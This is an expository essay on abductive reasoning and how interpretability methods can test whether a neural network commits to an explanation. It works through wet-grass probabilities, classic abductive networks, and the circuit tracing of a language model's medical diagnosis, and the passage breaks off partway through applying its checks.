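# Abductive inference inside neural networks: how to tell whether a network commits to an explanation

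## Abduction and the parts of a network where it could occur

Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain the observation if it were true. A doctor sees a fever and white spots on a patient's tonsils and concludes that the patient has strep throat. A homeowner finds the lawn wet in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight. Neither conclusion is certain. People make such inferences all day, mostly without noticing. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named this kind of inference, though philosophers still disagree about what the name covers.

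A newer question is whether artificial neural networks do something similar. A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic, and training on examples sets the numbers that the arithmetic uses. A language model (a network trained to predict text) will probably answer "rain" when asked why the lawn is wet, but that answer doesn't show how the network reached it. The network may have formed the hypothesis of rain early and worked from there. It may have kept both rain and a sprinkler as candidates and dropped the sprinkler only when it had to produce a word. Or the answer may rest only on learned association, as Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue of such models generally in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). Most research so far has focused on behaviour. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed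 the research on abduction in language models and listed poor understanding of the internal mechanisms among its main gaps.

### What counts as abduction

In Peirce's schema for abduction, someone notices a surprising fact that would not be surprising if a certain hypothesis were true, so there is some reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. As a deduction, this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Peirce knew this, and claimed only that the hypothesis deserves further consideration.

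The schema is very permissive. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, illustrates this with a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. We would expect this if burning is combination with oxygen, as Lavoisier held, but also if burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. The two theories contradict each other but both fit the schema, so the schema cannot be a rule for choosing between them.

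The schema also doesn't show where hypotheses come from. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears among the premises, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of it beforehand (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Peirce on Abduction*). Peirce wanted abduction to be the source of new ideas, but on this reading the new idea comes before the inference.

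Later writers distinguished generating explanations from choosing among them. Gilbert Harman's "inference to the best explanation", from 1965, is about choosing. One infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival, where "better" includes simplicity, plausibility and how much the hypothesis explains. Peter Lipton described two filters, one that produces a short list of plausible candidates and another that picks from the list. Salimi and colleagues apply this distinction to language models as hypothesis generation and hypothesis selection. Either step can fail on its own. Even a perfect selector will choose a wrong explanation if the candidates don't include the true one, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called believing "the best of a bad lot".

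Abductions also differ in how firmly one holds the result. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, separate weak abduction, which suggests a hypothesis as worth testing, from strong abduction, which tentatively accepts it. This distinction is separate from the one between generation and selection, because an investigator can select one hypothesis out of ten to test first without believing it. Peirce thought that an unlikely hypothesis was sometimes the right one to pursue, because it might open up more lines of inquiry.

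Philosophers disagree about whether abduction ends in accepting a hypothesis. On what Dellsén calls inferential accounts, the reasoner comes to believe the hypothesis outright. On probabilistic accounts, abduction only shifts probabilities towards the hypotheses that explain the evidence well. Dellsén leans towards a hybrid, in which accepting the best explanation is a shortcut that lets imperfect reasoners approximate the probabilities. Whether a network abduces is therefore a separate question from whether it commits to an explanation. A network that weighted several explanations without settling on one would fail to abduce on the inferential account but would succeed on the probabilistic one.

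The lawn example also shows how abduction differs from deduction and induction. Deduction goes from "it rained" and "rain always wets the lawn" to "the lawn is wet", and the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction goes from many rainy nights followed by wet lawns to the general rule that rain wets lawns. Abduction goes from the wet lawn back to the rain. Abduction is harder to distinguish from induction than from deduction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven says that induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction also appeals to how well the hypothesis would explain the facts. This distinction will be hard to apply to a system that learned everything from the statistics of text.

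New evidence can also easily overturn an abductive conclusion. The homeowner who then learns that the sprinkler was on a timer may drop the rain hypothesis, even though the lawn is as wet as before.

### The wet grass in numbers

Suppose that rain fell last night with probability 0.2 and that the sprinkler ran with probability 0.1, independently of the rain. Either one always wets the grass and nothing else does. That gives four cases:

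| Case | Before looking | After seeing wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0 |

Wet grass rules out the last row. The other three add up to 0.28, so dividing each by 0.28 gives the right-hand column. Rain now has probability 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71, and the sprinkler has 0.1 / 0.28, or 0.36. These are posteriors, the probabilities of the hypotheses given the evidence. They sum to more than one because both may have happened.

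Now a neighbour mentions that the sprinkler ran. Only the two rows with a sprinkler remain, and rain accounts for 0.02 of their total probability of 0.10, so its probability returns to the original 0.2. The sprinkler was enough to wet the grass by itself, so the wet grass no longer gives any information about rain. This fall in one cause's probability when another cause is confirmed is called explaining away. The fall can also be partial. If the sprinkler wet the grass only half the time, the probability of rain would fall only to 0.33.

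Rain and the sprinkler are independent until someone sees that the grass is wet. *Explaining away*, a lecture slide that credits the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives an example with the same structure, in which a house jumps. News of an earthquake then makes it less likely that a truck hit the house, even though earthquakes and trucks are unrelated. Confirming one cause can also raise belief in another, as Wellman and Henrion (1993) showed in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. This can happen when two causes work mainly in combination.

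So it matters which hypotheses are rivals. In a later paper, *Competition for Evidential Support*, Harman considers a detective investigating a death. "He was poisoned" competes with "he was strangled", even though both could be true, but not with "his heart stopped", which only adds detail to the poisoning explanation. Harman looked for a principle that distinguishes rival hypotheses from those that don't compete, and did not find a satisfactory one. An experimenter who finds two hypotheses active together inside a network has the same problem, since they may be two parts of one explanation.

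A system that stores 0.71 for rain and 0.36 for the sprinkler has a graded belief, a state that gives each of several hypotheses some weight. A system that stores only "rain" has made a commitment, meaning that one hypothesis drives whatever comes next and its rivals have little or no effect. Both systems give rain as the most likely cause, so the answer people usually look at does not distinguish them. Their answers differ when they are asked whether the street beyond the fence, which only rain could reach, is wet. The first gives 0.71 and the second gives an unqualified yes. If they are told that the sprinkler ran, the first lowers rain to 0.2, while the second must either keep rain or infer the cause again from the wet grass.

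### Where a hypothesis could sit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the network has a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token's position. This list is called the hidden state. If the network forms a hypothesis on the way to its answer, the hypothesis must be somewhere in these hidden states.

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, with some rescaling left out, as

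h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running total that each layer adds to. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. In the sentence "The lawn was soaked, though the sprinkler had been broken for weeks," the clues are at different positions, so attention has to bring them together before any layer can add something equivalent to "rain", a word the sentence never uses, to the stream.

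Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, that state can contain traces of both "rain" and "sprinkler", and addition alone does not eliminate either one. If a network does commit to one explanation, some later layer must add an output that counteracts the trace of the other, or later layers must stop responding to that trace.

To find a trace of "rain", researchers look for a direction more often than a single unit, because individual units tend to respond to several unrelated things. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that is strongly present in the hidden state when the concept is in play and weak otherwise. To measure its strength, researchers multiply the hidden state by the pattern, entry by entry, and add up the results. A direction or unit that responds to a recognisable concept is called a feature, though Barez and colleagues use the word only if it also has a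 causal effect on behaviour. They treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The rebuilt states lose a good deal of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 ran on states rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A hypothesis missing from the dictionary may therefore still be in the network.

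### Why a successful probe is not enough

The simpler tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict one piece of information from hidden states. For the lawn example, a researcher would collect hidden states from many stories where rain was the cause and many where the sprinkler was, train the probe to tell them apart, and test it on new stories. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information in a form the probe can use. If accuracy is low, the information may still be there in a form that this probe can't use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

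Inferring that a network uses a property because a probe can read it from the hidden states is itself an abduction, and a weak one. Calzavarini and Cevolani make this point about brain imaging, where researchers see activity in a region and infer the mental process that usually goes with it, although other things could have produced the activity. Belinkov (2021) raises a similar concern about networks in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe finds a correlation between hidden states and a property, but the network's predictions may not depend on that property.

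A network can give a wrong answer even when its hidden state contains the correct one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model picked the wrong one of roughly fifty candidates. A probe recovered the right candidate from the final layer 74 percent of the time, against about 2 percent by chance.

Researchers test what a network uses by changing its internal activity and observing the effect on its output. They can delete a feature (ablation), add a direction to the hidden state (steering), or copy a hidden state from one run into another (activation patching). Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a network that counts shapes in an image. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the positions of individual shapes with over 90 percent accuracy, but patching those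 positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet copying one shape's hidden state from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. The network produces its answer from a summary position, where probes could read the count by the middle layers but patching changed the answer only in the last ones. Although this was a single network on a toy task, the results clearly show that probes can detect information where it no longer affects the answer and miss it where it does. They also show that the layer where a probe can first read information is a poor guide to the layer where that information takes effect.

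Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a related test on a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, that was instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They split what a truth probe reads into sparse-autoencoder features, some of which also affected the model's answer. Deleting 16 of these shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27 percent. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, shared features flipped 12 percent and probe-only features 8.5 percent, so the probe-only features do have some effect on the answers. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read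 many task variables, but deleting the probes' directions gave no sign that the network especially depended on them.

Barez and colleagues warn that intervening with a steering direction may shift several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how the network normally produces it.

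### Five checks

For a claim that a network commits to an explanation, five things need checking, roughly in this order.

1. The input does not state the hypothesis. If the story mentions rain, a "rain" feature may be an echo of the word. This is Frankfurt's objection in practical form: something has to have generated the hypothesis.
2. Someone can read the hypothesis out of the hidden states, with a probe or otherwise, before the network gives its answer.
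3. The hypothesis affects the output. Swap "rain" for "sprinkler" inside the network and the street beyond the fence should go from wet to dry in its answer.
4. The network suppresses the rivals. A trace of the sprinkler may remain readable, which is harmless if removing it changes nothing. Where removing it does change the output, the network has a graded belief. It may still be abducing, on a probabilistic account, but it has not committed.
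5. The hypothesis works as an explanation of the observation. If the story adds that the sprinkler ran all night, "rain" should weaken, even though the grass is just as wet; a bare association between wet lawns and rain would not produce that fall. The addition has to come early in the story, because a network that has already committed might ignore it.

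## Network designs that carry out abduction

Researchers built networks to do abduction long before language models existed. These old designs are still useful because in most of them the builders set every connection by hand and know exactly what each one does. In some designs the hypotheses are active one at a time, and in others they compete until one wins. Other networks go from observation to cause in a single pass, without any competition. An investigator who looks only for competition could easily miss this last kind.

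### Abduction as a logic program

The most exact definition of the task comes from abductive logic programming, a branch of AI that states problems as logical rules. Ray and Garcez (2006), in *Towards the integration of abduction and induction in artificial neural networks*, use the example of an old car. The problem has four parts:

- The theory is a set of rules and facts. The car won't start if its battery is flat or its fuel tank is empty. The battery goes flat on wet days. The car overheats if its fan is broken. The lights are on.
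- The goal is the observation to explain, which is that the car won't start.
- The abducibles are the hypotheses that the system may assume: a wet day, a broken fan, an empty tank.
- The integrity constraints say what cannot happen. Here, the lights can't be on while the battery is flat.

An explanation is a set of abducibles that entails the goal when added to the theory and breaks no constraint. "It was a wet day" entails the goal only through a flat battery, which is ruled out because the lights are on, so it is not an explanation. "The tank is empty" is an explanation. So is "the tank is empty and the fan is broken", because the definition allows unnecessary abducibles. To exclude these, one can require a minimal explanation, meaning one with no smaller part that is itself an explanation.

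This is a narrow notion of abduction. It doesn't use probabilities, and the programmer lists the possible hypotheses in advance, so a network built to this specification can combine hypotheses but can't generate new ones. A hypothesis that passes the test may also be false, which is why the logicians Dov Gabbay and John Woods call abduction "ignorance-preserving", as *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) notes.

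### From program to network

Ray and Garcez translate such a program into a network of very simple neurons, each either on or off. A neuron is on at the next step if the weights arriving from active neurons add up to more than its threshold. The translation works like this:

1. Every statement, such as "the battery is flat", gets a neuron with threshold 1/2.
2. Every rule gets a neuron with threshold n − 1/2, where n is the number of conditions that must be true. Each of those conditions feeds the rule with weight 1, and any condition that must be false feeds it with weight −1. A rule that needs two things to be true has threshold 1.5, so it turns on only when both are on and nothing vetoes it.
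3. Each rule feeds its conclusion with weight 1, so a single active rule is enough to turn the conclusion on.
4. One extra neuron turns on when the goal follows, and another when something breaks a constraint.
5. A binary counter drives the abducibles, one bit for each, so that counting upwards runs through every combination of hypotheses.
6. A clock gives the rest of the network time to settle. If the goal is then off, or the constraint neuron is on, the counter advances. Otherwise the clock stops and the network stays as it is.

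The first three steps only give deduction. The abduction comes from the counter, which works by trial and error. With the car, the counter first turns on the broken fan, which makes the car overheat but doesn't stop it from starting, so the counter advances. It then tries the empty tank, which does stop the car from starting, and the network stops. If the user sends a signal to continue, the network stops again at "empty tank and broken fan". Every remaining combination includes a wet day and so breaks the constraint. The network has now found all the explanations, and it ends in a state that means "no more solutions".

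This method is slow when there are many abducibles. Three abducibles give eight combinations, but thirty give more than a billion. The neurons work in parallel to check each combination, but this doesn't reduce the number of combinations. Ray and Garcez suggest trying single hypotheses before pairs and pruning the search.

Ray and Garcez also describe a fault in which a wrong hypothesis stays active after the network has moved on to the next one. If overheating also breaks the fan, and a constraint rules out overheating, then "fan broken" and "overheating" keep each other on after the counter has moved past the broken fan. The constraint neuron stays on too, so the network passes over the empty tank, which is the right answer. Ray and Garcez fix this by adding to every rule a condition that switches off on alternate counts, which breaks the loop. A trained network might have no such fix,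 so activity that represents a hypothesis may only be left over from an earlier step.

In this design, only one combination of hypotheses is active at a time, and the others are completely off. The network commits to each candidate in turn and then to the one that passes the test. But averaged over the whole search, each hypothesis is active about half the time, which someone might mistake for graded belief.

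*Abductive reasoning in neural-symbolic systems* (D'Avila Garcez, Gabbay and colleagues, 2007) presents this kind of search alongside a design that works backwards from the observation. The second design uses a group of networks based on modal logic, in which a statement can be true in one possible world and false in another. If each network stands for one world, contradictory hypotheses can be active in the group at once without conflict, so finding "rain" and "no rain" active together would not be evidence that the group has not settled on an explanation. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues left open which design would be easier for a network to learn.

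### Hypotheses that compete

A cheaper approach is to turn on all the hypotheses at once and let them suppress one another. Take one unit for rain and one for the sprinkler, and give them constant inputs of 0.71 and 0.36, the probabilities from the wet-grass example. Each unit also subtracts from the other, in proportion to its own activity:

rain = max(0, 0.71 − w × sprinkler)

sprinkler = max(0, 0.36 − w × rain)

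Here w is the strength of the inhibition. The units adjust gradually until neither changes any more, and where they end up depends on w:

| Inhibition (w) | Rain | Sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2.5, rain ahead at the start | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2.5, sprinkler ahead at the start | 0 | 0.36 |

With weak inhibition, both units stay active and represent a graded belief, though their activities no longer equal the correct probabilities. Once w exceeds 0.36 / 0.71, or about 0.51, the sprinkler unit's activity is zero and the network is "winner-take-all": it has committed to rain. The rain unit has the same activity at w = 0.6 as with no inhibition, so detecting the commitment requires checking the sprinkler unit.

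When w is above about 1.97 (0.71 / 0.36), either hypothesis can suppress the other, and the one that gets ahead first wins, even if it has weaker support. With w at 2.5 and the sprinkler hypothesis ahead, the input to rain would have to rise above 0.9 before rain could take over, and the switch would be abrupt. The order in which evidence arrives should therefore have a large effect on the outcome in this kind of network, but hardly any in one with weak inhibition.

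A transformer has no loop of this sort within a single pass, but attention creates a related competition between positions. It exponentiates a score for each position and divides by the total, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. A position whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose score is 5 higher gets about 148 times. The lower weight never quite reaches zero, so a transformer may keep a trace of a rival explanation even after committing to one.

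The philosopher Paul Thagard built the best-known abductive network of the competitive type. His program ECHO, which Thagard (1989) introduced in *Explanatory coherence*, has one unit for each proposition, whether evidence or hypothesis. A hypothesis and the evidence it explains excite each other, and so do two hypotheses that explain something jointly. Hypotheses that contradict each other, or offer separate explanations of the same evidence, inhibit each other. A special unit, fixed at 1, feeds the evidence. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives the rule for updating a unit's activation a, which runs from −1 (rejected) to 1 (accepted):

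new a = a(1 − d) + net × (1 − a), if net is positive

new a = a(1 − d) + net × (a + 1), otherwise

Here net is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs and d is a decay rate. Thagard usually sets excitation to 0.04, inhibition to −0.06 and decay to 0.05.

With these settings and wet grass as the only evidence, rain and the sprinkler both settle at about 0.17, weakly accepted. Adding the neighbour's report, which only the sprinkler explains, raises the sprinkler to about 0.51 and lowers rain to about −0.17. This resembles explaining away, but rain falls too far. In the probability calculation, learning about the sprinkler returned rain to 0.2, its value before the wet grass was observed. In ECHO, rain ends up below its starting point of zero, as if a running sprinkler were evidence against rain. This suggests testing trained networks by comparing the "rain" feature in a story where the sprinkler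 explains the wet lawn with the same feature in a story without a wet lawn. If it is lower in the first story, the hypotheses are probably inhibiting each other.

Thagard doesn't regard this as a defect. He thinks acceptance and rejection describe people's attitudes to hypotheses better than degrees of belief do. He also argues that ECHO is a less demanding approximation to probabilistic reasoning. His largest network, on Copernicus's dispute with Ptolemy, has 143 propositions. A probabilistic version would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, and ECHO's weights could directly supply only 469 of them. ECHO can use base rates and differences in how well a cause explains an effect when these are known. Because the hypotheses of one theory support each other, they tend to be accepted or rejected together, so such a network would probably commit to a whole story about the night before rather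 than to "rain" by itself.

A more basic limit of ECHO is that a person has to tell it which hypotheses explain what. It only selects among hypotheses, but in *Abductive Inference* (2010) Thagard counts generating them as part of abduction too. In *Models of Scientific Explanation*, he and Abninder Litt tried to model both generating and selecting hypotheses with simulated brain cells.

Thagard and Litt's model represents each idea as a list of 100 numbers, spread over a population of 2,000 to 3,200 neurons. An operation called circular convolution binds two lists into one of the same length. The rule "a causes b" is a sum of three bound pairs: "antecedent" with a, "relation" with "causes", and "consequent" with b. The binding is roughly reversible, so the network can recover a noisy version of a from the rule. When b occurs unexpectedly, a small group of neurons signals surprise, which starts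 a search for a rule with b as its consequent. The output population settles on a pattern, which the model compares with the patterns for known ideas. It selects an answer only if one idea matches much better than the rest. A satisfaction signal then replaces the surprise signal, and the network settles a second time, which Thagard and Litt treat as accepting the hypothesis.

This design predicts graded activity followed by commitment. The noisy pattern can resemble several candidates to different degrees until the threshold selects one. But the demonstration didn't really test this prediction, because the model's three rules (a causes b, c causes d, e causes f) gave each effect only one possible cause.

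### Going straight from observation to cause

In *On the Nature of Explanation*, which appeared in a 1995 collection, the philosopher Paul Churchland treats explanatory understanding as the activation of a prototype. On this view, we understand why something happened when we see it as a case of a familiar type, which requires neither search nor a contest between stated hypotheses. One of his examples is a small network that learned to tell the sonar echoes of naval mines from those of rocks. Training divided the possible states of its middle layer into two regions, one for mines and one for rocks, each with a typical case near its centre. A new echo puts the network into a state in one of these regions, and the network then treats the echo as an instance of a kind it already has a lot of information about.

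Matthew Brown, a former student of Paul Churchland's, applies Churchland's theory to language models in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). On Brown's account of the theory, concepts are attractors, regions that nearby states tend to move towards, and abduction is "vector completion", in which a network produces an accurate output from a noisy or incomplete input. For example, a wet lawn would be an incomplete picture of a rainy night, and the network would fill in the rain. Clear inputs end up near a prototype and ambiguous ones near a border, so the theory allows for both commitment and graded belief.

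Brown says that the changes in network design since Churchland's main works are mostly unimportant philosophically, but at least one seems quite important for the question of commitment. An attractor needs a loop so the state can keep moving until it reaches the prototype. Churchland's recurrent networks had loops, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers and loops only by taking the text it writes back in as input. Successive layers could imitate a few rounds of settling, but the design doesn't guarantee that the state will reach a prototype by the last layer.

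A more common worry is that prototype activation is just recognition, and that calling it explanation adds nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, cognitive scientists still disagree about whether explanation is belief revision or the activation of patterns in a neural network. Peirce's view strengthens the worry, because he held that the reasoner has some conscious control over abduction, whereas prototype activation is fast and unconscious. One response is that abduction has two levels, and that an adequate account must cover both pattern activation and higher-level deliberate reasoning. This is reasonable for people, but it leaves open whether a network that only activates patterns performs abduction.

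Engineers starting from statistics arrived at a similar idea, the recognition network, which learns to output causes when it receives observations. To train one on the lawn example, we generate 1,000 imaginary nights from the known probabilities, record whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran and whether the grass got wet, and train the network to recover the causes from the state of the grass. The grass will be wet on about 280 nights, and on about 200 of those it will have rained. Under the usual training penalty, which is heavy for confident mistakes, the best possible output for rain when the grass is wet is 200 / 280, or 0.71. For the sprinkler it is 0.36. Because the network learns the whole mapping from effects to causes during training, it can output the correct posteriors without comparing the two hypotheses or having any connection between their output units.

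This design therefore gives graded beliefs by default, and it commits to one explanation only if something else forces it to, such as a later step that keeps only the top answer. It can also lose the information that at least one of the causes must be real, since two separate outputs of 0.71 and 0.36 don't record this. If later layers treated the outputs as independent, they would give "neither" a probability of 0.18, even though the wet grass rules it out. To avoid this, the network needs some representation of the combinations of causes. It also has to learn explaining away, and will lower the probability of rain after a report that the sprinkler ran only if its training included nights with such reports. Language models also learn by predicting under a penalty of this kind, which is a reason to expect graded beliefs in them, and some experiments on transformers have looked for such beliefs.

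### Abduction outside the network

Some systems that include a neural network carry out abduction outside the network. *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) joins an image-recognition network to a logic program. The system receives images of handwritten equations made of the symbols 0, 1, + and =, each equation labelled correct or incorrect. It is not given labels for the individual symbols or the rule for "+", which varies from task to task.

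At first the network may read an equation as 1 1 1 1 1, which can't be an equation. A search procedure then marks some of the readings as doubtful and replaces them with blanks, leaving 1 _ 1 _ 1. The logic program fills the blanks with symbols that would explain the label, such as 1 + 1 = 1, and adopts the calculation rule this implies. The network then trains on the corrected symbols, and the cycle repeats. Dai and colleagues limit how many readings the program may change at once. If it could change all of them, it could always find a consistent explanation, but one unrelated to the images.

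The method beat three kinds of neural network, including a transformer, whose accuracy dropped quickly towards chance as the test equations got longer. It also did better than forty human volunteers on a simplified version of the task. In a chessboard puzzle, it judged about 98 percent of boards correctly, against 74 percent for an image network working alone.

The system commits to an explanation, because its hypotheses are definite. But a probe on the image network would find only the symbols and not the calculation rule, which is in the logic program. The image network learns from the abductions, and by the end of training it recognises "+" directly, without doing any abduction itself. A language model could likewise reproduce explanations without abducing them, if it learned from text in which people had already worked them out.

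### How hard abduction is

All of these designs either take shortcuts or take a very long time, because abduction is computationally hard. *The Computational Complexity of Abduction* (Bylander et al., 1991) proves that finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data is NP-hard in general, which means that every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from hypotheses that exclude one another, hypotheses that cancel one another's effects, and the requirement to find the most plausible explanation rather than any adequate one. The paper also identifies a restricted class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Thagard notes that Gregory Cooper had proved in 1990 that inference in probabilistic networks is also NP-hard, so using probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty.

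The time a transformer takes for a single pass grows only modestly with the length of the input. If NP-hard problems have no fast exact solution, as computer scientists believe, no single pass can get every abduction right. But this limit concerns the worst cases, and choosing between two possible causes of a wet lawn takes almost no computation. In Thagard's tests on fifteen applications, larger ECHO networks needed no more steps to settle than small ones, though a network that settles quickly may not settle on the best explanation. Any fast system, including a person, would make mistakes on problems with dozens of incompatible hypotheses, so such mistakes are poor evidence that a network doesn't abduce.

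The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different objection, most fully in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). How good an explanation is depends on everything else one believes. "The sprinkler ran" is a simple explanation if the sprinkler is on a timer, but a strained one if the town has banned watering lawns. Fodor argued that a classical computer works on the local form of each sentence, which doesn't determine how much the sentence would complicate the rest of one's beliefs. The computer could consult every belief each time, but that would take far too long. He thought neural networks were even worse off, because a unit's identity depends on its connections, so one can't move the same belief from one theory to another to see which theory is simpler.

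ECHO partly answers Fodor. Each unit responds only to its neighbours, but the state the network settles into depends on all of the links, so local steps do produce a global property. Fodor could fairly reply that Thagard had already done the hard part by selecting the 143 propositions that mattered and drawing the links between them.

His point about units looks weaker now. In Thagard and Litt's model, an idea is a list of numbers that can be used in any rule and remain the same idea. Directions in a transformer's residual stream can be reused in much the same way, and attention can bring in information from anywhere in the text. This removes the obstacle in principle, but it doesn't show that a network finds the right information when it is needed.

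People also probably don't meet Fodor's standard, since they often overlook relevant facts. A system that consulted a reasonable sample of its beliefs might abduce about as well as they do. If so, his objection counts against ideal abduction but not the ordinary kind. We can measure how far a given network falls short by mentioning the watering ban once, several pages before the wet lawn, and checking whether "rain" gets stronger.

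## Finding an explanation that the input never states

In the networks of Thagard and of Ray and Garcez, every hypothesis had its own labelled unit. The units of a trained language model have no labels, so anyone who suspects that the model has formed a hypothesis must first work out where to look. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest attempts to do this. The researchers described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, without naming the disease that best fits the symptoms. They asked which other symptom to check for, then traced how the model arrived at its answer.

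### Building a readable copy

Much of a transformer's processing happens in its MLPs, whose individual neurons are hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the MLPs' work with units that are easier to interpret. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder reproduces a computation by predicting, from an MLP's input, what the MLP will add to the residual stream.

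Each unit of the transcoder, or feature, reads the residual stream at one layer. If its input exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and at every later one. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

training penalty = reconstruction error + λ × feature activity

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the MLPs, the second rewards using few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which only about 235 are active on an average token. That is few enough for people to examine, but the copy has a reconstruction error of about 22 percent. Researchers read passages that activate a feature to find out what it responds to, then label it.

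Errors at one layer carry over into the next, so Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected version of the copy for each prompt they study. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run and add "error nodes", which correct for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the copy reaches the output the same way Haiku does.

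### From features to a graph

Once attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a multiplication:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The input to the later feature is the sum of these contributions. In an example with invented numbers, a "pregnancy" feature has activity 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "preeclampsia" feature, so it contributes 2.0. "High blood pressure" contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and "headache" contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The total is 3.4, and pregnancy accounts for 59 percent of it. If the threshold is 1, the preeclampsia feature is active.

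An attribution graph collects these contributions for a whole prompt. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its edges are the contributions between them. Researchers choose one word of the output and trace backwards to see what supported it. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

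Hundreds of nodes may still remain. Researchers then manually group features that have similar meanings and roles, and draw a simplified diagram with one box for each group. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this work takes a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words.

The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervene on the original model. They usually inhibit a group of features by setting each one to a negative multiple of its normal activity, a stronger change than setting it to zero, and then observe how the other features and the output respond. They choose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they can't redraw the groups to fit the result.

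### The pregnant patient

The patient in the prompt is a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is high (162/98), and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Haiku has to name one other symptom to check. Its most likely answer is "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. Haiku mentions preeclampsia only later, when it justifies its answer.

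Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the model could have reached its answer in two ways. If it relied on words like "headache" and "gestation" often appearing near "visual disturbances" in medical text, the graph's edges should run straight from the symptoms to the answer. If it inferred a disease from the symptoms and then inferred the disease's other symptoms, the edges should pass through features for the disease.

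In the main path that Lindsey and colleagues found, features for the pregnancy, pain, headache, blood pressure and liver results activate features for preeclampsia. These in turn activate features for other signs of preeclampsia, including the two that Haiku gives as its most likely answers. Features for biliary disease (disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts) are also active. Biliary disease would explain the pain, nausea and liver results, but not the blood pressure.

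Pregnancy is by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. This makes medical sense, but pregnancy is a precondition for preeclampsia, not a symptom of it, so it works more like the prior probability of rain than like the wet grass. The graph therefore isn't enough to tell whether the network activates the diagnosis because it would explain the symptoms or only because it is associated with them.

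Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the preeclampsia features. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and Haiku's top answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in biliary disease.

### Applying the first three checks

The first check is that the input doesn't state the hypothesis. The word "preeclampsia" is absent from the prompt, and some of the active features respond most strongly to that word in other texts, so they can't be responding to the word itself here. But Lindsey and colleagues also included features in the same group that respond to discussions of preeclampsia's symptoms. The prompt discusses those symptoms, so these features might be active without any diagnosis. The case passes this check because of the features for the word, and would be much weaker without them.

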